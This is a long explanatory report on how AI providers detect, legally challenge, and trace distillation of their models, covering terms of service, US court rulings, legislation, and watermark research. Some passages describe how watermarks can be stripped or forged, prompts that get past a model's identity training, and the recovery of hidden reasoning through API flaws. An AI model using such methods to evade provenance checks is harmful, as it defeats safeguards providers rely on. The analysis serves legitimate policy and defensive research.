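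Martindale suggests that direct attacks may be easy enough to stop, but that distillation from bought conversations remains hard to catch. Analyzing the prompts in those conversations doesn't help, because they can come from ordinary users.

The provider can still look for the intermediary. Anthropic tries to identify accounts that belong to proxy services, and an unauthorized reseller may leave traces in payments and network addresses even if its users' questions aren't suspicious. This helps less when the seller runs an application that has permission to use the model, because the provider might see only a popular product.

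Buyers of transcripts can't choose the questions, ask for a better answer or have the model explain a step. Those extra calls undid much of the effect of antidistillation sampling, so altered text might be more effective against a buyer. But the provider wouldn't know which conversations a distiller would buy, so it would have to alter the answers of everyone whose conversations might be sold.

### Sharing information between companies

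According to the advisory, Chinese laboratories spread their requests across several American providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. Each company therefore sees only part of a campaign. The agencies recommend comparing activity across companies, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

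One provider's discovery can help other providers because distillers share suppliers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about the pool could expose several campaigns.

Khilar's experiments suggest that even a tip identifying only some of a campaign's accounts can be valuable. Starting from 30 percent of the accounts, the method found 96 to 100 percent of them by looking for others whose topics shifted in the same way. That result is optimistic because Khilar gave the method the campaign's size and set its thresholds with knowledge of the test data.

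Privacy promises limit how much companies can share. Amazon's guarantee to its cloud customers lets Amazon look for distillers itself, but doesn't let those customers' prompts be combined with Anthropic's own records.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a small software company and others act on the warning without checking it, the company could lose access to every leading model. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence behind each warning and treating the warning as a reason to investigate. But the evidence will sometimes be a customer's prompts, which are the hardest thing to share.

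## Whether terms of service and the law stop training on outputs

A provider that identifies a distiller can close the distiller's accounts. But it needs a court or a government to stop the distiller from using answers already collected, or to make the distiller pay for them. In the United States, the provider has a weak legal case against the training itself and a stronger one against the deception some distillers use to gain access.

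### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. They also forbid extracting outputs automatically, getting around rate limits and bypassing protective measures. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain a similar ban on competing models and also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks".

Anthropic's rule starts out broader. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* bars customers from using Anthropic's services to train or develop any AI model without written permission. It then allows models that don't compete with Anthropic's own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarization or search. It rules out general-purpose chatbots, models that write open-ended text, and "using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, the last item would also cover a permitted sentiment tool, since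 a developer would normally train it to reproduce Claude's labels. Customers also may not help anyone else break these rules.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compare the clauses of several other companies. Google's terms for the Gemini API, as of February 2025, barred users from developing models that compete with its services. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, as of July 2024, covered any other AI service, whether or not it competed. Meta's license for its open Llama 2 model forbade using outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 license dropped that rule and instead required developers to put "Llama" in the resulting model's name.

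None of the three largest providers claims to own its models' outputs. OpenAI transfers "all of its right, title, and interest" in them to the customer, according to a May 2026 version of its terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Anthropic tells customers that they own their outputs, and Google said in 2025 that it wouldn't claim ownership. A customer therefore owns the text but has agreed to restrictions on training with it. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms, which Henderson and Lemley quote, transferred the company's rights in outputs "if any". The main legal weakness is that a provider may have no such rights in the first place.

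### Copyright in a model's answers

A software company can usually enforce a license because it owns the copyright in its program, so a customer who breaks the license's conditions is copying without permission. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies have no such right in their models' answers, so they may have nothing to license.

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The poem has no human author because the model determined the rhymes and the words. The company that built the model has an even weaker claim than the user, since it didn't choose the subject. If anyone owns a copyright in a response, it is probably a customer who contributed enough original writing.

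Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights either. An automated process sets the individual numbers, and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about weights under EU and Canadian law. Copyright may protect the software that runs a model, but a distiller who only collects answers copies neither the weights nor the software.

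Sokhansanj also rules out copyright and sees little more hope in patents. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and the leading laboratories haven't alleged that it does.

### The Westlaw ruling

A September 2026 decision seems at first to favor providers. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each court opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The passages labeled "great" answers were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

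ROSS did something close to distillation, since it trained a competing product on pairs that Westlaw's editors had in effect matched. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them. The court stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

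That reasoning would also count against a company that trains a chatbot on another chatbot's answers, but only if copyright protected those answers. Human editors wrote Westlaw's headnotes, whereas a language model writes its responses, so a provider that sued a distiller for copyright infringement would probably lose before the court considered fair use.

The ruling may cause AI companies more trouble as defendants, because people did write most of the books and articles the companies trained on. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reach almost immediately. But the court emphasized that ROSS's system, which returned passages from existing opinions, wasn't generative.

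### Whether a contract can fill the gap

A provider without a copyright can still argue that the customer broke a contract. Most US courts enforce a website's terms if users had reasonable notice of them. They readily enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on the site. A notice beside the sign-in button falls in between. ChatGPT and Claude both give notice at sign-in, and Claude also requires new users to accept its terms, so a distiller with an account has probably made a contract.

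The harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. State law governs contracts, and courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract depends on an agreement and so isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this approach, and a provider would want its case heard in one of them.

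The Second Circuit took a different view in a 2022 case about song lyrics. Genius, a website where fans transcribe songs, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The court rejected its contract claim because Genius was using it to control copying, which copyright law governs. An AI company that sues over answers it doesn't own would be in a similar position.

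William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in a 2024 ruling on the social network X's suit against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts from X. He held that federal law preempted X's claims about scraping and selling data, and wrote that X wanted to "entrench its own private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms like those AI companies use are at risk in the Second and Sixth Circuits and perhaps in the Ninth, which includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

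The comparison with X is imperfect because X's users had written the posts and anyone could read them, whereas a provider generates each answer for a particular customer, often for payment. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a promise to pay makes preemption less likely. Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. On this reasoning, the ban on training is easier to enforce against a large business that negotiated its agreement than against the holder of a free account.

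Courts may also object that the ban restricts competition. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but judges are more suspicious when it deals only with those who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court found that a software company had misused its copyright because its license banned licensees from competing for 99 years. The misuse doctrine applies to copyright claims, but Henderson and Lemley think antitrust law and public policy could defeat similar terms in an ordinary contract.

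Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger can train on them without having promised anything. Similarly, Anthropic says SenseTime bought Claude conversations from data vendors. Anthropic can cut off a vendor that breaks its terms, but the purchase didn't make SenseTime a party to those terms. A provider might accuse a buyer of tortious interference, which means wrongly causing someone else to break a contract. X included such a claim in its suit against Bright Data.

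### Trade secrets and hidden reasoning

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. AI laboratories can protect much of their work as trade secrets, including training methods and weights. Ordinary answers are harder to protect because, as Sokhansanj points out, anyone with an account can get them.

The best precedent for providers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. The defendants had collected huge numbers of life-insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up one quote, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten Compulife's business. The Eleventh Circuit allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed. A provider could argue by analogy that ten million answers collected through thousands of false accounts reveal something no ordinary customer could learn, even though any single answer is public.

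Sokhansanj doubts that this would work, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software. The analogy is also weak because Compulife's quotes came from a database that existed before anyone requested them, and a language model has no such database of answers. The provider would have to identify the secret in some other way, perhaps as the model's general ability to solve problems.

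The claim is stronger for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning traces, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Panfilov and colleagues did show that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from three companies' models. Providers encrypt those traces, which is the kind of effort to keep them secret that the law requires. Withholding reasoning may therefore give a provider legal protection that it doesn't have for visible answers.

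That protection probably wouldn't extend to trace inversion, which rebuilds the reasoning from the answer. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and a rebuilt trace comes from text the provider chose to release. OpenAI's terms forbid reverse engineering, but the European version makes an exception where local law overrides the ban. US courts disagree on whether such bans are enforceable.

Encrypting a trace also doesn't clearly protect it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and a trace written by a model probably isn't one.

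In one recent lawsuit, the plaintiff accused the defendant of misappropriating trade secrets by jailbreaking a model. Sokhansanj reports that observers considered the claim highly questionable. The parties settled before the court ruled on it, so the case set no precedent.

### Hacking law and false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a license-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate the act, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court's test was whether a person had entered a part of the system that was closed to them, regardless of why they wanted the information.

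A customer who buys answers under their own name and trains on them is in much the same position as that officer. They may have broken the terms of service, but they got the answers through an account they were allowed to use.

Distillers who hide their identity are more exposed to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public state website. Sokhansanj thinks the act could also apply to a distiller who uses false accounts or proxies to regain access after a provider has cut it off. Anthropic says proxy services use stolen API keys, which would be the closest match to *Cuomo*. A paid account in a false name is less certain, because the distiller uses its own password. Henderson and Lemley think the act is unlikely to help model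 developers much.

A provider could also sue for fraud, regardless of who owns the outputs. A Chinese laboratory that claims to be an American start-up gets a service that Anthropic would have refused to sell it. The amount of the loss would be harder to prove. If the laboratory paid the listed price, the damage came from the competing model, and the provider would have to show how much the fraudulent access improved that model. Nobody has publicly measured this for a frontier system.

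### Enforcement so far

Providers have mostly enforced their terms by closing accounts. In 2024, OpenAI banned a developer for building a bot that imitated a presidential candidate. That year it also threatened to ban users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic banned thousands of accounts linked to Chinese laboratories.

Lawsuits have been much rarer. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although people broke them openly. Stanford researchers had trained a model, Alpaca, on ChatGPT's answers, and other groups had published whole datasets of text from OpenAI's models. The companies could easily have afforded lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suspect the companies held back because they might lose. A defeat would also have ended the deterrent effect of an untested clause.

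Meta's experience with Llama shows how a weak copyright claim can fail. The company sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unauthorized copies of the model's weights, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

Elon Musk's testimony in his 2026 trial against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that developers routinely break these terms. Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and Sokhansanj quotes him as adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". xAI would be easier to sue than a laboratory in China, because a US court can reach its assets and its founder has admitted the distillation in court. But for a contract claim, OpenAI would also have to show which outputs xAI used, what it trained on them, and which terms it had accepted.

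### Action by the US government

In its April 2026 memorandum NSTM-4, quoted earlier, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is a vital part of developing open models. The memorandum states the administration's position but doesn't make training on outputs illegal.

Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on April 15, would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of the foreign entities responsible. According to Just Security, it would also authorize sanctions against them. IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after meeting on April 22.

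In July, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, supported the bill but urged Congress to fix four problems first. It objected that the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms. This reliance is a serious flaw if Henderson and Lemley are right, because the sanctions would then punish breaches of terms that a court might refuse to enforce. Companies could also widen the offense by rewriting their terms.

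Members of both parties introduced a second bill in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI developers share more information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Representative Whitesides. Competitors who cooperate this way may worry about antitrust law. Sokhansanj notes that an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information ran only until September 30, 2026, while Congress considered a longer renewal. The bill addresses the problem that each provider sees only part of a campaign, without deciding who owns a model's answers.

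The US government has been cautious about sanctions. By June 2026, a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The case against DeepSeek was that it contributed to China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). By mid-October, the government had still not listed any company for distillation, Zhou reported.

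The strongest recent measure applies to chips and doesn't restrict access to a model's answers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to outside data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries.

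Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay would be longer than most defenses against distillation could plausibly cause, although the estimate comes from a company with an interest in the rule. The rule could also make distillation more attractive to laboratories short of chips. American developers were tightening access to their models in the same month, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

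### What terms achieve without a court

Terms of service are useful even to a provider that never sues, because they give it a clear reason to close an account and give customers advance notice. They can also strengthen a later lawsuit. A customer who returns under a false name after a ban has knowingly evaded a refusal of access, while a first violation may be only a breach of contract.

Established companies have more reason to comply than anonymous distillers. A lawsuit could force them to hand over training records, and an accusation alone can embarrass them. In 2023, a news report alleged that a prominent researcher had left Google because it trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google publicly denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's data. The clause thus has some influence on companies that value their reputation, even if a court might not enforce it. Musk's testimony suggests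 the influence is limited.

Terms are much harder to enforce against a laboratory in China. If the laboratory used resellers and false accounts, the provider first has to prove who was behind them. A US court could then award damages, but the provider could collect them only from assets within the court's reach or with the help of a foreign court. A company like Alibaba, which does business and raises money internationally, is more exposed than a start-up that operates only in China.

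The people most likely to obey the terms often pose the least threat. Henderson and Lemley warn that such clauses discourage good-faith research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, once told users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You". At the time, researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company removed the sentence after they complained. A ban on training can similarly discourage researchers who can't afford a lawyer.

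The graduate student mentioned earlier, who trains a small model on answers she bought under her own name, would have to take such a clause seriously. If her model writes open-ended text, Anthropic's rules forbid it, even though it could hardly take customers from Claude. She can ask for written permission, but if she wants to test Anthropic's defenses against distillation, she would be asking the company to approve research that might embarrass it. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute could exempt research like hers and still punish the use of stolen credentials.

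## Whether copying can be proved from the finished model

A provider that wants to enforce its terms may have no record of the distiller collecting its outputs, because the distiller used other people's accounts or bought transcripts. The provider can then examine only the rival's finished model, which works much better if it watermarked its text before anyone collected it.

### How a student inherits a watermark

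A common type of watermark acts on one token at a time. Before the teacher chooses a token, a program uses a secret key and the last one or two tokens to split the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. It then makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose a favored token. After the word "periods," the favored tokens might include "thus" but not "so," and after another word it might be the reverse. A reader won't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens.

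A student that imitates this text picks up the same lean. To test a suspect model, the provider has it write *T* tokens and counts the favored ones, *G*. If the key favors a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, an unrelated model should write about *γT* favored tokens. The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds this:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

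Suppose the key favors half of the vocabulary and the suspect model writes 5,600 favored tokens out of 10,000. Then

$$z = \frac{5{,}600 - 5{,}000}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10{,}000}} = \frac{600}{50} = 12$$

The p-value, which is the chance that an unrelated model would score at least this high, is about 2 × 10⁻³³.

The formula assumes that each token is a separate coin toss. Repetition breaks this assumption, because the same words always get the same result from the key. If the 10,000 tokens were 1,000 different ones repeated ten times each, there would be only 1,000 tosses, and 560 favored tokens among them would give a *z* of 3.8. The score can also mislead if the provider prompts the model with watermarked text and the model quotes it, because the favored tokens then come from the prompt and aren't evidence about training.

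Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, therefore counted each combination of words only once and skipped any that already appeared in the model's prompt. Without these rules, their test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ on text from models that had never trained on watermarked text, falsely indicating that they had. With the rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

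### How much watermarked text leaves a trace

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary pairs. The table shows what share of the training data had to be watermarked for each test to succeed.

| | Provider kept the text it sold to the suspect | Provider has no such record |
|---|---|---|
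| Student's weights are public | 1 percent (*p* < 10⁻³⁰) | 5 percent (*p* < 10⁻⁵) |
| Student answers only through an API | 1 percent (*p* < 10⁻¹⁰) | 10 percent (*p* < 10⁻⁵) |

Copying is easier to prove when the student's weights are public, because the provider can run its own watermarked text through the student and read the student's prediction at every position. With only API access, the provider has to keep querying the student until it generates the relevant phrases, which took on the order of 10,000 queries.

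Further training weakened the watermark but did not erase it. When 10 percent of the original data carried the watermark, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A commercial laboratory would usually train its model much longer after distillation, so less of the watermark might remain.

Later work covers more of what distillers collect. *TextSeal* (2026) found that students inherit watermarks from reasoning traces. *Watermark Basins* (2026) queried students of four teachers from outside and identified 96 to 100 percent of the students at a p-value threshold of 5 percent. That threshold would be too loose for an accusation, since a provider that tested 1,000 innocent models would flag about 50. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hides a pattern in the scores a teacher gives, so a student trained only on those scores acquires recognizable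 habits. This could help trace companies that use a teacher to grade data, as Anthropic says Z.AI did with Claude.

### Choosing tokens a student will learn

An ordinary watermark boosts every favored token equally, including those a student would hardly ever write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* adapts antidistillation sampling to choose tokens more carefully. Instead of steering the teacher toward tokens that harm a proxy student, it steers the teacher toward tokens that would teach the proxy to favor the key's tokens. The score for a token *t* is

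$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where *q*_t is the probability the proxy gives the token, *g*_t is 1 for a favored token and 0 for any other, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for all favored tokens.

Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.50, "thus" 0.45 and "beverage" 0.05, and the key favors "thus" and "beverage". Then *L* is 0.50, and the scores are −0.25 for "so", 0.225 for "thus" and 0.025 for "beverage". An ordinary watermark would boost "thus" and "beverage" equally, while this method boosts "thus" nine times as much. This method needs one run of the proxy per token, half as many as antidistillation sampling.

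On GSM8K, at the same teacher accuracy, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. That is still weak evidence, since one in a hundred models that had not trained on the teacher's outputs would get a p-value that low. The student trained on answers to only 7,473 problems, and a larger dataset would probably give stronger evidence. Stronger settings also gave clearer evidence but could badly damage the text. At the setting used to test partly watermarked data, the teacher solved only 52 percent of the problems.

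### Removing or forging a watermark

A distiller can try to remove the watermark from the text before training or from the student afterwards. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on students trained on 200,000 watermarked answers.

Their most effective method, neutralization, compares the student's predictions before and after training. Suppose the trained student has become more likely to write certain words after "the", whatever the sentence is about. That change probably comes from the watermark, because changes from learning about a subject would vary with the rest of the sentence. The distiller then lowers the scores of those words after "the" whenever the student writes, without learning the watermark's key.

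The table shows results for a watermark that depends on one preceding token, measured on 30,000 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Llama student. The conversation score is out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before training.

| | p-value | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing before training | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrasing that avoids suspected favored tokens | 0.74 | 2.94 |
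| Neutralization after training | 0.012 | 4.02 |

The student lost much of what it had learned with paraphrasing but none of it with neutralization. Pan and colleagues conclude that neutralization removes the watermark thoroughly, but the p-value fell from 0.10 to 0.012 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a provider with a larger sample might still find the watermark. Neutralization also works only while the student is generating text, so if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without it.

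A provider could make the watermark depend on more of the preceding tokens so that it is harder to work out, but the student then has more combinations to learn. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a watermark that depended on three preceding tokens left no detectable trace in a million tokens of the student's writing. *TextSeal* found inherited watermarks with a window of three tokens, though its test had direct access to the student's predictions.

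Distillers who use several teachers may weaken the evidence of copying without trying to. When Pan and colleagues mixed text from two teachers whose watermark keys favored opposite halves of the vocabulary, the p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. This was an extreme case, but adding more teachers with random keys also made detection harder. The student performed just as well.

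An inherited watermark can also mislead an investigator. *DITTO* (2025) describes how to extract the watermark from a student model and add it to another model's writing, so that the text appears to come from the original teacher. Someone could plant forged text in a public dataset, and a developer who trained on it might then appear to have copied a model it never used.

These attacks matter because companies already use watermarks. Pan and colleagues note that Google put its SynthID-Text watermark into the Gemini chatbots, and *Radioactive Feedback* cites an August 2026 Anthropic page on how Claude's text watermark works.

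### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

The best-known evidence of copying is a model that gives another model's name as its own. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) searches for such slips with prompts designed to get past a model's training about its identity. Its strictest measure counts a slip only when the model claims to be something else, such as Claude or GPT, without any hint in the prompt. A slip suggests that the training data contained text in which an assistant used that name, but public chat logs contain plenty of such text. The absence of slips proves little, because a careful distiller can delete every mention of the name.

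*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. It measures how well each version predicts text from several possible teachers, using the average loss per token. If the loss on one teacher's text falls from 1.3 to 0.8 between versions, while the loss on another's falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, the first is more likely to be the teacher. Comparing the drops matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

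The method ranked the actual teacher first for all 19 students that the researchers trained themselves. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it. But the method failed for all seven when the researchers used only R1's answers, without its reasoning. That is a serious limitation for identifying commercial teachers, whose reasoning outsiders normally can't see.

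Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder than ranking them. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold using students of some teachers, then applied it to students of a teacher they had left out. When they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

Their results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b show that resemblances between models can be hard to interpret. R1 and a Qwen model ranked highest as possible teachers, but the researchers found signs that both had learned from OpenAI's o1. Gpt-oss may therefore resemble R1 because both resemble o1. The researchers also had no close earlier version of gpt-oss and used the much older GPT-2 XL instead, so they treat the result as highly uncertain.

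Other methods need different access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers, and its method can leave the teacher unnamed. The paper tests the method on models that other groups made by further training R1's students.

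### Claude's reasoning and two Chinese models

Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning through flaws in the providers' APIs, then looked for signs that open models had learned from such text. They gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the first 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They counted the short word sequences that K3's answer shared with the opening of Claude's answer.

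On science and mathematics problems, Kimi K3's overlap rose from 0.160 without Claude's opening to 0.305 with it. On other subjects, it rose from 0.203 to 0.289. The overlap hardly changed for the comparison model, Thinking Machines' Inkling. Kimi K3 also showed no significant change when it received the opening of Inkling's reasoning, so it doesn't simply adopt the style of any text it continues.

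Z.AI's GLM-5.2 also changed its wording after only four words of Claude's reasoning. It then shared 15 of its 40 most characteristic words and phrases with Claude, up from none. Many of the shared phrases were variations on "hmm let me reconsider". But a program trained to tell the two models' reasoning apart still did so very well, though its score fell from 0.99 to 0.94, where 0.5 would mean guessing.

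Neither model showed any sign of having memorized Claude's reasoning word for word. Even Kimi K3 would have needed around ten billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage.

Panfilov and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish that distillation caused these effects. They had few problems to analyze, and their recovered traces may differ from the originals. The results do suggest that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had learned from text much like Claude's, but they don't show where that text came from. The experiments also don't test the American agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5, because they used Claude reasoning from Opus 4.8.

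### Copying by accident

A developer can train on a teacher's text without querying the teacher. Customers post its answers online, and programmers publish records of their sessions with agents. Panfilov and colleagues found 6,708 such sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Sander and colleagues point out that people hired to write training data sometimes use ChatGPT to do it. A developer may also train on text from an open model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs.

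Even a perfect watermark test shows only that some of the teacher's text, or text imitating it, reached the student. A tiny p-value makes coincidence implausible, but it doesn't show how much of that text the student saw, since watermarked text can produce such a value even when it makes up only 1 percent of the training data. Several other kinds of evidence could help distinguish deliberate copying from accident.

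The most direct approach would be to use a separate watermark key for suspected accounts. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* already considers watermarking only suspicious streams of requests. If a student model carries a pattern that the provider used only for those accounts, it probably didn't learn that pattern from ordinary web text. The student's developer could still say that it bought the text from the account holder without knowing its origin, but the provider would at least know which accounts to investigate.

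The provider would have to choose the number of keys carefully. If it tests a model against 1,000 keys and wants at most a 1 percent chance of any false match, each match needs a p-value below 0.01/1,000, or 10⁻⁵. If every account had its own key, a distiller that divided its queries equally among 1,000 accounts would also get only 0.1 percent of its data from each, leaving little evidence for any one key. Assigning one key to each group of accounts that seem to work together would be more useful.

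If a model's resemblance to a teacher jumps between two versions released a few months apart, the slow accumulation of the teacher's outputs on the web is a less convincing explanation. Investigators could check whether other models trained on web text from the same period show a similar jump. If they do, the web text probably caused it.

Matches to another model's hidden reasoning would be stronger evidence of copying than matches to its ordinary answers, because customers don't normally see hidden reasoning and so can't post it. Such matches wouldn't be conclusive, since some older models displayed their reasoning and people who extract hidden traces may publish them.

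### Tracing compared with altering the answers

Watermarks can reduce answer quality for honest customers much less than antidistillation sampling does, because a slight bias toward certain words rarely changes whether an answer is correct. They also leave the text just as useful to a distiller. In *TextSeal*'s experiments, students trained on watermarked reasoning scored between 77.7 and 81.0 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for a student trained on unwatermarked reasoning.

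Both defenses are vulnerable to distillers who rewrite the text or rebuild the reasoning with another model, but it is harder for a distiller to confirm that a watermark is gone. A distiller who has cleaned altered text can train a small student on it and see whether the student's score recovers. Testing for a watermark requires the provider's key, so the distiller may learn only after releasing the model that a trace survived.

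Altered answers can weaken a careless distiller's model even if the provider never learns who collected them. A watermark doesn't make the rival's model any less capable, and it gives the provider evidence only after that model has been trained. If an anonymous group has already published the weights, the provider may be able to prove where the training text came from but have no way to withdraw the copies of the weights.
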